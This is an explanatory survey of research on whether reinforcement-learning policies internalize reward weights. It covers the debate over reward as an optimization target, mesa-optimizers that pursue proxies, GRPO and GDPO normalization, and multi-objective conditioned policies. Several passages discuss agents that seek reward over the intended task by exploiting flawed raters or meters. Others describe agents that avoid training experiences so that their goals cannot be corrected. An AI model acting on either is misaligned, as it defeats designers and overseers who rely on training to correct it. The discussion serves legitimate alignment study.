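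One objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that try to maximize it. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. He also rejects the argument from theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy. Those theorems apply when value estimates spread to every state, including, in his example, a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. A real agent does not try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself. He grants that many people value reward weakly and some strongly, and he expects generally intelligent agents to have some secondary interest in it.

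Turner has narrowed the argument twice. He originally argued that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but wrote in November 2022 that this is not true in general. For example, when the delivery robot is trained under (0.8, 0.2), a trip along the canal has an advantage of −1.2, so the update makes the hill road more likely even though the robot didn't take it. Turner now writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In September 2023 he added that the post addresses *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without using a model to predict what its actions will lead to.

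His claim about the reward signal leaves the question of relative weights open. A robot could internalize the weights without being a reward optimizer if it cared about minutes and energy at a rate of one to four but not about the number on its reward counter. If the designer changed the weights to (0.5, 0.5) and continued training, a robot that pursued the counter itself would switch to the canal path as soon as it learned of the change. The robot that cares about minutes and energy would switch only after enough new updates had changed it.

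The claim that reward is a reinforcement schedule bears on the weights more directly. If Turner is right, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 influence which habits grow, but those habits may not all trade units for minutes at the same rate. The robot might avoid a climb that would save a minute and use three units, yet accelerate so hard from junctions that it uses ten units for each minute saved. No single pair of weights would fit both habits. A consistent rate could still develop, but it would need a further cause, such as training in towns varied enough that inconsistent choices lose reward.

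### Whether selection favours aiming at reward

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees in the comments on Turner's post that learned policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything, but he doubts that this prevents them from aiming at reward. He argues that once a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore tend to select policies that choose actions this way. He considers their higher score a strong initial reason to expect such a policy, even if the details of the search could prevent training from finding it.

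The argument depends on the reward being an imperfect measure of the task. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of a system trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by considering which action people will rate highest. Similarly, if the delivery robot's energy meter reads too low on cold days, a policy that accounts for the meter's error will outscore one that saves real energy.

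No agent tries everything during training, but Christiano thinks this would make an agent care about the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes replies that an agent may form its goals before any mismatch appears. If reward and task completion go together in the first few examples, the agent may come to want either or both. An agent that wants to complete the task and understands its own training may then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes also notes that *regularization*, which is often added to training to favour simpler networks, can favour a policy that gets slightly less reward. Richard Ngo agrees with Byrnes about exploration, but thinks Turner states his conclusions far too strongly.

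For relative weights, the selection argument implies that the pressure to get them right depends on how much reward the policy loses through a wrong trade-off. Suppose a robot trained under (0.8, 0.2) treats a minute as worth three units of energy instead of four. Its only mistake is to refuse shortcuts that use between three and four extra units per minute saved. If it refuses one that saves two minutes for seven units, it loses 0.8·2 − 0.2·7 = 0.2 points. If it meets such a shortcut once in 50 trips, it loses an average of 0.004 points per trip, which is small compared with the score of −14 for a trip over the hill road. A robot that ignored energy altogether would accept a shortcut that saves one minute for 20 units, and lose 3.2 points each time.

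The pressure weakens quickly as the robot approaches the right trade-off. If shortcuts are spread evenly across the possible trade-offs, halving the robot's error halves both the number of wrong choices and the average reward lost on each, so the total loss falls to a quarter. Selection should therefore make the relative weights roughly right long before it makes them exact, and noise in the updates may obscure the remaining pressure. A policy that explicitly predicts reward could handle close cases better, but it would first have to learn the reward formula accurately enough to tell which option earns more.

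### When training produces a planner

Chris van Merwijk, who wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Hubinger and others, commented that their paper already implied Turner's basic point. He is willing to call the reward function an objective, but agrees that it affects the policy only through reinforcement and does not encode the policy's goal, so he and Turner disagree partly about the word "objective". The 2019 paper also discusses when training would produce a network that searches through possible actions instead of relying on stored rules.

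Hubinger and colleagues compare the two approaches with a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Training supplies P bits in total and has to prepare the network for N situations, each of which calls for a different policy. If the network searches, it adds x bits in whatever situation it faces, but training must spend f(x) bits on building that ability. The optimization available in each situation is then

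(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². The table gives the best amount of search for different numbers of situations.

| Situations (N) | Best search, in bits (x) | Bits per situation with search | Without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, search is hardly worth building when there are ten situations, but with 200, training works best when all its effort goes into search, because stored rules would spread that effort too thinly. They acknowledge that some of the model's simplifications are questionable, including the assumption that no two situations share a policy.

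They also suggest that a preference for short programs favours search. The list of turns through one long maze can take more space than a general method for solving mazes, so training might produce the general method even if it uses only one maze. A penalty on computing time has the opposite effect and favours ready-made rules. Training must also be able to reach search through small improvements, which is difficult if a partial search algorithm earns no more reward than none. In 2019, they thought most networks probably consisted of tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it.

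A planner that compares routes needs some way to rank a fast route that uses more energy against a slow one that uses less. If it ranks routes the same way in every town, its choices will imply that a minute is worth the same amount of energy in each. A robot that follows stored rules doesn't need a consistent trade-off between time and energy. So if the argument is right, robots trained in many different towns will trade time against energy more consistently in new towns than robots trained in a single town.

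### Why the planner may use a proxy

Even a planner with a consistent objective may have the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues describe training as a choice of network parameters θ that maximizes the base objective:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

A planner's own objective, O_mesa, determines its policy, but training scores only the policy. In one example, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights the lamp, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp. But a planner that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light behave identically, so they get the same score and training can't favour the one that maximizes light.

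A proxy can also save computation. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. They expect more pressure towards proxies in complex environments, where working out how actions affect the base objective takes more computation. They also suggest that planners may pursue proxies first and the base objective only later, because pursuing the base objective requires extra machinery to connect it with the proxies.

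Proxies can distort relative weights. Suppose nearly all of the robot's energy in training goes on climbing, at half a unit per metre. A planner that counts a minute as eight metres of climb makes the same choices as one that counts it as four units of energy. If the robot later carries heavier parcels and each metre takes a whole unit, the planner will use up to eight units to save a minute. It will behave like an optimizer with weights of about (0.89, 0.11), although the trade-off inside its network hasn't changed. A planner may also hold only an approximate version of the objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call *approximate alignment*. The delivery robot, for example, could count a minute as 3.5 units of energy in every town.

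### Agents that plan with a model

*Part 2* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning defines a model of the environment as a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. An algorithm is *model-based* if it has or learns such a function, and model-free otherwise. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* likens this distinction to the difference between two tic-tac-toe players, one that searches for the best move from the rules and one that looks up every position in a giant table. The two play identically, but if the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, the searching player could adapt while the other would need a new table.

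Reward can enter a planner's calculations directly. If the designer writes w1·r1 + w2·r2 into the robot's planning program, the program calculates that sum for each route. Changing the weights in the running program from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) immediately sends the robot along the canal. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, does so, but he doubts that it resembles any real system trained by reinforcement learning.

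Designers can also train a model to predict reward and plan with its predictions. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this avoids some of the problems with proxies, because training selects for accurate predictions even where a wrong prediction would have led to good behaviour. They caution that the training data still don't determine what the model predicts in new situations. The data may also leave the trade-off between time and energy undetermined. If every training route uses two units of energy per minute, then with weights of 0.8 on time and 0.2 on energy, the total reward for m minutes is −0.8m − 0.4m = −1.2m. A model that subtracts 1.2 points per minute and ignores energy predicts this perfectly, and so does one that subtracts 0.6 points per unit of energy and ignores time. The designer can keep the intended trade-off by having the model predict time and energy separately and combining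 the predictions with fixed weights in the program.

Many planners look only part of the way ahead and use a learned estimate for the rest. Hubinger and colleagues note that the best chess and Go programs at the time combined hard-coded search with learned heuristics. In a robot that plans this way, changing the weights may affect only part of the calculation. For example, the robot might plan the first four minutes of each route, which use four units of energy on either route, and rely on estimates learned under (0.8, 0.2) for the remainder. Those estimates are −10 for the hill road and −12.4 for the canal path. After the designer changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5), the first part scores −4 on both routes, so the totals are −14 and −16.4, and the robot still takes the hill road. If it planned all the way to the customer, it would calculate the correct totals of −20 and −17 and choose the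 canal path.

Commenters on Turner's post disagreed about whether an agent that understands its training would necessarily seek more reward. Turner described an agent that has learned to seek raspberries and could get a blueberry with a much larger reward. He argued that it might avoid the blueberry because it predicts that the update would make it seek blueberries in future. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry unless something else outweighed the reward. Like Turner's agent, a robot that cares mostly about speed might avoid experiences that would teach it to save energy, and so keep relative weights that further training would otherwise correct.

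Turner's restriction to model-free methods applies to the training algorithm, but a model-free algorithm can still produce a network that plans. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments in which recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, learned optimization algorithms. Turner noted that starting from a pretrained language model changes what reinforcement can act on, and he returned to such models in a 2025 essay on reward hacking.

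A network with memory could even work out the weights, if it received its reward as an input after each trip. A hill trip that scores −14 and a canal trip that scores −16.4 give two equations:

10·w1 + 30·w2 = 14

16·w1 + 18·w2 = 16.4

The only solution is (0.8, 0.2). Training under one fixed setting would not reward the network for learning this calculation, because the answer would always be the same. If the designer changed the weights between episodes without revealing them, a network that could infer them would get more reward than one that always used the same compromise.

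## Experiments that change the reward weights between training runs

Researchers can test whether reward weights shape a policy by training the same starting model several times, changing only the weights, and comparing the results. If the return on a component falls when only its weight has risen, at least one of the policies does not maximize the weighted return it was trained on. But the cause may be how the training algorithm turned rewards into updates rather than the objective the network learned.

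### Four weights on a length limit

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on competition-level mathematics problems with two rewards. The correctness reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The length reward was 1 if the response had at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0 otherwise. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and set the length weight to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 in separate runs. They did this with both GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a training algorithm widely used for language models, and GDPO, their own variant.

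They then collected 16 responses to each problem in several test sets. Before training, the model went over the limit in 85.6% of its responses on AIME 2024, a set of hard contest problems, and answered 55.4% correctly. The table shows the results after training.

| Length weight | GRPO, overlong | GRPO, correct | GDPO, overlong | GDPO, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
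| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 0.8% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 3.9% | 54.7% |

Lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.75 raised the share of overlong responses by 0.4 points under GRPO and 1.3 points under GDPO. At a weight of 0.5, the share was 0.2 and 0.6 points higher than at 1.0, respectively. It rose clearly only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the weights does not reliably convey priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than the other.

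The differences are small enough for chance to matter. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and each figure is based on 480 responses, so 0.4 points is about two responses. The published figures for this experiment also don't include an estimate of how much results would vary across repeated training runs. Still, accuracy under GRPO rose with every cut in the length weight, from 50.2% to 53.3%, which is the direction the designers wanted.

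Similar behavior at different weights could also be optimal. Suppose a short response to some problem is right with probability p and a long one with probability q. With a length weight of w, the expected rewards are p + w and q, so exceeding the length limit increases expected reward only if q − p is more than w. The long response must be more than 50 percentage points likelier to be right at a weight of 0.5, and more than 25 points likelier at 0.25. GRPO training at a weight of 1.0 removed nearly all the long responses, and accuracy fell by about five points. This suggests that the limit reduces accuracy little on most problems, although training may also have improved the model's short answers. If so, an optimizer of the stated objective would keep most of its responses short at all four weights.

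At every weight, the GDPO policy was more accurate on AIME than the GRPO policy and had fewer overlong responses. At equal weights, for example, its average reward per problem was 1.529 (0.531 for accuracy plus 0.998 for length), compared with 1.481 (0.502 plus 0.979) for GRPO. A policy that another beats on both objectives is not optimal for any positive weights, so the GRPO policies did not maximize their own training objective on these problems. The nominal weights cannot explain the gap, because they were the same for both algorithms.

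### How GRPO can cancel a weight

GRPO compares responses to the same question. The model writes a group of responses, and the training program computes a weighted total reward for each one. It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals spread. The result is the advantage that scales the policy-gradient update. If response j has correctness c_j and length reward l_j, then

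r_j = c_j + w·l_j

A_j = (r_j − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose a question is so hard that every response is wrong, but some are short and others long. All the c_j are then 0, so mean(r) is w·mean(l), std(r) is w·std(l), and

A_j = (w·l_j − w·mean(l)) / (w·std(l)) = (l_j − mean(l)) / std(l).

In any group where only one reward varies, that reward's weight cancels, so a length weight of 0.01 would produce practically the same update as a weight of 1. This happens whether every response is wrong or every response is right, because subtracting the average removes the constant correctness reward.

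The *nominal weights* are the numbers in the objective, and the *effective weights* are the influence each reward has on the updates. An example batch of two groups, with four responses each, shows how much the two can differ. In the mixed group, the responses cover every combination of right or wrong and short or long. In the other group, all four responses are wrong and two are short. The table shows how much a right answer or a short response adds to the advantage.

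| | Length weight 1.0 | Length weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed group, right answer | 1.41 | 1.94 |
| Mixed group, short response | 1.41 | 0.49 |
| All-wrong group, short response | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average over both groups, right answer | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Average over both groups, short response | 1.71 | 1.24 |
| Length relative to correctness | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Cutting the nominal length weight to a quarter lowers the effective weight of length relative to correctness only from 2.4 to 1.3. The effective ratio is 2.4 even when the nominal weights are equal. The nominal weight matters less as the model gets more questions entirely wrong. How much of the flat response this explains depends on how common such questions were in the NVIDIA runs.

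Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *LightningRL*, with language models that can fill in several tokens at once. They rewarded accuracy and speed, and warn that when every response in a group is wrong, only the speed reward affects the update, so training can push the model towards fast, wrong answers. They therefore discarded a question unless at least one response was right and the responses differed enough in speed. A filter like this still keeps groups in which every response is right, where a weight on speed would also cancel under GRPO.

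A reward's scale can also distort its influence. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without answer keys, using one reward for agreement between a model's answers and another for its confidence in each token. Agreement runs from 0 to 1, while the confidence reward's scale depends on the model's vocabulary size. When they combined the two before normalizing, the confidence reward dominated each token's update by roughly a factor of ten. They avoided this by normalizing each reward separately, but they tested only equal weights.

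The simplest way to stop a weight from cancelling is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. In the all-wrong group, the advantage is then w·(l_j − mean(l)), which shrinks with the weight. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task in which a model had to call software tools in a set format. Over five runs with a small model, GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time on average with the division and 0% without it. They attribute the failure to instability in training. Another possible reason is that the correctness reward, which ran from −3 to 3, outweighed the format reward, which ran only from 0 to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives format full influence in groups where nothing else varies.

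GDPO keeps the division but applies it to each reward before the weights:

A_j = w1·(c_j − mean(c))/std(c) + w2·(l_j − mean(l))/std(l).

A reward that does not vary within a group contributes nothing to the advantage. In the all-wrong group, a short response now adds 2·w2 to the advantage, so the advantage still depends on the weight. In the two-group example, cutting the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25 reduces the influence of length relative to correctness from 2.0 to 0.5, the fourfold cut the designer intended. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which leaves this ratio unchanged.

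Normalizing each reward separately also keeps distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a model writes two responses, each of which can earn two rewards of 1, and one response earns nothing. GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 and the other −0.71, whether the better one earns one reward or both. GDPO gives these same advantages if it earns one reward and doubles them if it earns both.

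### Rewards that are easy to earn

Because GDPO preserves the weights in its updates, cancellation cannot explain why its policies also barely differed between weights of 1.0 and 0.5. This may be partly because staying short was optimal at all these weights. Liu and colleagues instead attribute it to a difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to stop within 4,000 tokens much faster than it can learn harder mathematics. When they trained a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, both algorithms reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 of 500 steps. Correctness fell during these early steps and recovered later, more strongly under GDPO.

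A lower weight makes the early updates towards short responses smaller, but a long run leaves time to make up the difference. If halving the weight doubled the time needed, the model would still reach the limit by about step 200. Both runs would then end with nearly all responses short, even though the weight had affected every update.

Normalizing within groups also keeps a reward influential when the model already earns it almost every time. If one response in a group of 16 is overlong, the standard deviation of the length reward is about 0.24, and that response gets an advantage of about −3.9 before weighting. If half the group were overlong, each overlong response would get −1. Even with a weight of 0.25, the single overlong response gets a penalty of 0.97, about as large as the penalty for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are wrong.

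Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, address this by shrinking the weight of a reward as the model comes closer to earning all of it. They replace each weight w with

w·(1 − s)^p,

where s is the average reward in the current batch as a fraction of its possible range, and p sets how strongly the weight shrinks. If format is at 95% of its range and correctness at 40%, then with p = 1 equal nominal weights become 0.05 and 0.6, a ratio of 1 to 12.

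In their tests with correctness and length rewards, GDPO improved correctness substantially only once the length reward was near its maximum, which fits the idea that training satisfies the easy reward first. Averaged over several training runs per method, their method answered 49.9% of problems correctly across four test sets, compared with 42.6% for GDPO, and its responses were 856 tokens long, compared with 487. Raising p from 0.75 to 1 raised the average correctness reward from 0.533 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.923 to 0.899, so changing the balance during training shifted behaviour slightly in the intended direction. This test varied p but not the nominal weights.

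Liu and colleagues tried a different remedy, paying the length reward only when the answer was also correct. The share of overlong AIME responses then changed much more with the weight:

| Length weight | GRPO, overlong | GDPO, overlong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 51.2% | 32.8% |

The increase was steady under GRPO, but on AIME nearly all of the GDPO increase came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75, although Liu and colleagues describe a steady increase under both algorithms. On MATH, an easier test set, the share rose with each cut under both algorithms but never exceeded 6.4%.

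The new rule removes one source of distortion in GRPO. When every response in a group is wrong, all the rewards are now zero, so the group no longer pushes the model towards short wrong answers. The rule also changes which policy is best. A short response now earns p·(1 + w) on average, so a long one is better when q is more than p·(1 + w). Suppose a short response is right 20% of the time and a long one 32%. Under the original rule, the gain of 12 points is too small to justify the length at any of the four weights. Under the new rule, a long response is better whenever w is below 0.6, so an optimizer would switch from short to long responses when w drops from 0.75 to 0.5. The model may therefore have responded more strongly to the weights because the best policy changes more often in the tested range, and not because it had internalized them more fully.

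In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) don't use reward weights to control trade-offs, calling them unreliable because rewards differ in scale and calibration. They instead train one policy for each reward, plus one for responses that fail on any of them. The policies share one language model and differ mainly in a learned prefix. To choose the next token, the program adds up the reward policies' scores for each possible token, using chosen weights, and subtracts the failure policy's score.

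The idea comes from a result about policies penalized for diverging from a reference policy. The best such policy for a weighted sum of rewards is proportional to the product of the best policies for the individual rewards, each raised to the power of that reward's weight. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of log-probabilities.

Liang and colleagues tested three settings on a tool-calling task, each time giving one policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25. Each setting gave the best result on the measure that matched its most heavily weighted policy: 31.5% of calls correct, 98.1% in the right format, and an average of 108 tokens of reasoning. These weights act while the model is running, so the test shows that someone can steer the combined policy without retraining. It does not show whether a policy trained on a weighted sum internalizes the weights.

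### The same rewards under different algorithms

The effect of a set of weights can also depend on the algorithm and its settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. These are in effect weights on four reward components, each equal to 1 in its own combination and 0 in the others.

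Booth and colleagues trained ten agents with each of 5,196 reward settings and ranked the settings by how well the agents did at the true task. They then changed the learning rate or the discount factor and ranked the settings again. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that two rankings agree on the order of only 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They also compared four algorithms on 107 reward settings. Five of the six pairwise comparisons gave values between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth, between the policy-gradient methods PPO and A2C, gave 0.25.

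Three features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from these numbers. The scores add up performance over the whole of training, so they depend on how fast an agent learns as well as on its final policy. Unlike the learning rate, the discount factor can change which policy is best. And with only ten agents per setting, random variation will lower the correlations. But the most extreme cases were not due to chance. Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times with rewards of (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), which were positive only when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty. The average score was between 4,965 and 20,234 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 86,653 and 101,922 with 0.8.

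They also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose the four numbers, an algorithm, and the algorithm's settings. Of these people, 22 tried several reward settings and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of the 22 had earlier tried a reward setting that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), which scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, and then submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100), which scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

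Designers commonly adjust weights until the behaviour looks right, so the weights may compensate for quirks of the training method. The delivery robot's designer, for example, might settle on 0.8 for time only because one algorithm learned too slowly at 0.7. If a researcher later inferred a weight of 0.7 from the robot's choices, that would differ from the nominal weight but not necessarily from what the designer wanted.

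### Training data that outweighs the reward

In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try new actions. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that on many standard datasets, offline training produces safe policies that perform well even when the reward is zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward.

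This happens because offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assume that actions unlike those in the data will turn out badly. This encourages the policy to stay within the recorded behaviour over the long term, a tendency Li calls a survival instinct. If the data cover only certain kinds of behaviour, few policies can do this, and those few may all be good. Suppose the delivery robot learns from recordings of drivers who always kept to the road and reached the customer. With a reward of zero, all the recorded routes score the same, but the algorithm still rates leaving the road as worse, so the robot learns to drive sensibly even though its reward doesn't favour doing so.

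Li proves that, under certain conditions on the data, offline training can find a nearly optimal and safe policy from any reward in a given class, even if the true reward is not in that class. Online training, where the agent learns by trial and error, is known to be much more sensitive to the reward. Good performance by an offline policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward weights influenced it. If the data strongly constrain the policy, training with weights (0.8, 0.2) and with (0.5, 0.5) could produce the same routes, and the routes could look optimized in both cases.

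### What a clean comparison must control

Behaviour may not match the weights because the algorithm cancelled a weight, one reward saturated early, or the data left no real choice. In these cases the nominal weights never influenced the network as intended, so the network could hardly have internalized them. An experimenter studying internalization has to rule these causes out.

The experimenter first needs to predict how the best policy changes with the weights. In a small environment, they can calculate the best policy for each setting of the weights, as Booth and colleagues did to check whether their participants' rewards described the task. For a language model, estimating how much extra length improves accuracy on each type of problem would show roughly where the best behaviour should change. The experimenter can then choose weights on both sides of that point. If all the weights favour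 the same policy, the experimenter cannot distinguish a model that ignores them from one that follows them perfectly.

During training, the program should record each reward's contribution to the advantages and the share of groups in which only one reward varies. If the nominal ratio changes fourfold but the effective ratio changes by less than a factor of two, the runs differ less than their nominal weights do. Everything else should stay the same across runs, including the starting network, the data, the algorithm and its settings, and the overall size of the reward. The size matters because many programs penalize a language model for drifting from its starting point, and without normalization, halving all the reward weights doubles the weight of that penalty relative to the rewards.

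Runs should be long enough for results to settle, and the comparison should cover the whole training curve. Joarder and colleagues trained one model on agreement alone and another on agreement and confidence together, in effect changing the weight on confidence from zero. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained on agreement alone was ahead at step 60, with a score of 75.0%. Between steps 120 and 140 it fell from 71.8% to 0.0%, while the other model stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200. The apparent effect of the weight therefore depends on the step at which the models are compared. Each result comes from a single run, so repeated runs with different random seeds would also be needed to separate the effect of the weights from chance.

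Li's result suggests two further controls, one run with a weight set to zero and one with its sign reversed. If these runs behave like the others, that reward was not driving the behaviour, and the differences between its positive weights mean little. If they behave differently, the experimenter still has to score each policy under the other runs' weights and test it on new kinds of problem.

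## Policies that take the weights as an input

Robots trained separately under different objective weights also differ in their experience and in the randomness of training. A preference-conditioned policy takes the weights as an input, so an experimenter can change them while keeping the network the same, and any consistent change in behaviour must come from that input. But the policy's response to the input is itself learned. The policy may weigh outcomes by the numbers it receives, or it may have learned a separate habit for each range of numbers.

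### How one network learns many trade-offs

Suppose the training program draws new weights for each trip and gives them to the delivery robot along with the map. The robot's network has two parameters, a and b, and scores the hill road as a + b·w1, where w1 is the weight on time. The robot takes that road with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Both parameters start at zero, so the advantage of a hill trip is the same as it was for the untrained fixed-weight robot, which is 1.2 under weights (0.8, 0.2) and −1.5 under (0.5, 0.5).

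With a step size of 0.1, a hill trip under (0.8, 0.2) raises a by 0.06 and b by 0.8 times as much, 0.048. A hill trip under (0.5, 0.5) lowers a by 0.075 and b by 0.0375. If we ignore the small change in probability between the two trips, a ends at −0.015 and b at 0.0105. Since b is now positive, the hill road's score rises with the weight on time. With further trips, the score becomes positive for time weights above 2/3 and negative for lower ones, which is the correct rule for this town.

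In this calculation, the objective weights set the size and sign of each update and are also an input to the network, so the parameters attached to that input can learn how the weights relate to the updates. A network trained with fixed objective weights has no such parameters. But the rule "take the hill road if w1 is above 2/3" is still a heuristic, and it gives wrong answers in towns with different roads.

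Larger systems also use a critic to estimate future returns. In MOPPO, a multi-objective version of the policy-gradient method PPO, the critic receives the weights too and estimates the return on each objective separately. MOPPO uses these estimates to compute an advantage for each objective, then combines the advantages using the weights. The critic needs the weights because they affect where the robot will go next, and so how much time and energy the rest of the trip will take.

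Abels, Roijers and colleagues developed an early network of this kind for agents whose objective weights change over time, for example because fuel becomes more expensive (*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A network trained only on the current weights may forget how to act under earlier ones, so they trained theirs on each stored experience under two sets of weights, the current set and a random earlier one. In their test game, a cart mines two ores and burns fuel. The possible weights fall into seven regions, each with a single best policy.

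Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained one network for all linear weights, using solutions found for some weights to improve its estimates for others. Suppose the delivery robot has found only the returns (10, 0) for a speed weight of 0.6, but has found (7, 6) for a weight of 0.5. At 0.6, (10, 0) scores 6 and (7, 6) scores 6.6, so the training program uses (7, 6) as the target for both weights. Earlier methods updated a network's estimates for each set of weights using only the solutions found for those weights.

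They tested the method on a tree with 64 leaves, each holding different amounts of six nutrients. The agent starts at the root and chooses left or right until it reaches a leaf. Because the researchers knew every leaf's contents, they could compare the agent's weighted return with the best possible one for each set of weights. The agent's return fell short by 0.6% on average, compared with 1.6% for a version of Abels and colleagues' method. This is strong evidence that the policy scores well across many weights. But the agent was trained and tested on the same tree, so it could have done equally well by memorizing the 64 routes and which one is best for which weights.

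Yang and colleagues also used the weight input to infer which objectives a new task rewarded. They kept the network fixed, gave the agent only a single reward number, and searched for the input weights that earned the most reward. When the new task rewarded only protein, the search put 0.96 of the weight on protein within 15 episodes. It was less accurate in the video game Super Mario Bros., where it put the largest weight on the wrong objective in two of five single-objective variants. In the variant that rewarded only killing enemies, it put 0.39 of the weight on coins and 0.23 on enemies. This may be because several weightings led to similar play.

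### Good scores without the weights

Researchers usually judge preference-conditioned agents by the whole set of returns they can reach. *Hypervolume* is the volume of the region of possible returns that lies below at least one return in the set and above a chosen reference point. *Expected utility*, in its original form, takes the best weighted return in the set for each weighting and averages the results.

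Suppose one robot scores (6, 4) on speed and energy when speed has the larger weight, and (4, 6) when energy does. A better-trained robot ignores the weights and always scores (7, 6). With the reference point at (0, 0), the first robot has a hypervolume of 32 and the second has 42. If all weightings are equally likely, their expected utilities are 5.5 and 6.5. The second robot does better on both measures, even though it ignores the weights, because it is better at the task.

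If the first robot responded backwards, earning (4, 6) when speed matters more and (6, 4) when energy does, its scores wouldn't change, because neither measure depends on which weights produced which return. Its true average would be only 4.5. Some later studies calculate expected utility from the return that each weighting produces, which would reveal the backwards response, but the robot that ignores its weights would still score highest.

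De las Heras Molins and colleagues found this problem in three games: Tetris, a version of Snake with 256 snakes, and MOBA, a battle game between two teams of five. They trained 30 agents for each method in each game and tested the selected agents on 30 evenly spaced weightings. Two of the methods, ordinary PPO and a version of MOPPO without the weight input, produce agents that cannot respond to weights.

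| Game and measure | PPO, no weights | MOPPO, no weights | MOPPO with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris, hypervolume | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Tetris, expected utility | 5.68 | 5.71 | 5.82 |
| MOBA, hypervolume | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| MOBA, expected utility | 2.31 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Snake, hypervolume | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| Snake, expected utility | 1.99 | 1.76 | 1.97 |

PPO beat the conditioned agent on both measures in MOBA and Snake. The conditioned agent beat the version of MOPPO without weights every time, but by only 6% and 3% in MOBA. The measures are therefore more informative when the two agents differ only in the weight input, but a small gap could still mean either that the agent uses its weights only slightly or that it uses them heavily with little benefit.

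The researchers propose measuring *controllability*, how reliably changing the weights changes behaviour in the intended direction. For each objective, they rank the 30 weightings twice, by the weight on that objective and by the return earned on that objective, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that the rankings match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed.

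| Game | Reward | Points per event | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0 to 1 | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Dropping a piece quickly | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating a piece | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience | 0.00169 | 0.74 |
| MOBA | Dying | −1 | 0.52 |
| MOBA | Destroying a tower | 4.53 | 0.06 |
| Snake | Dying | −1 | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | 0.1 | −0.16 |
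| Snake | Eating another snake's remains | 0.01 | −0.66 |

The mid-game switch to rotating pieces occurred in a single episode of Tetris, where control was good on all three objectives. The correlations come from runs the researchers selected for good play, so they do not show how much controllability varies between training runs.

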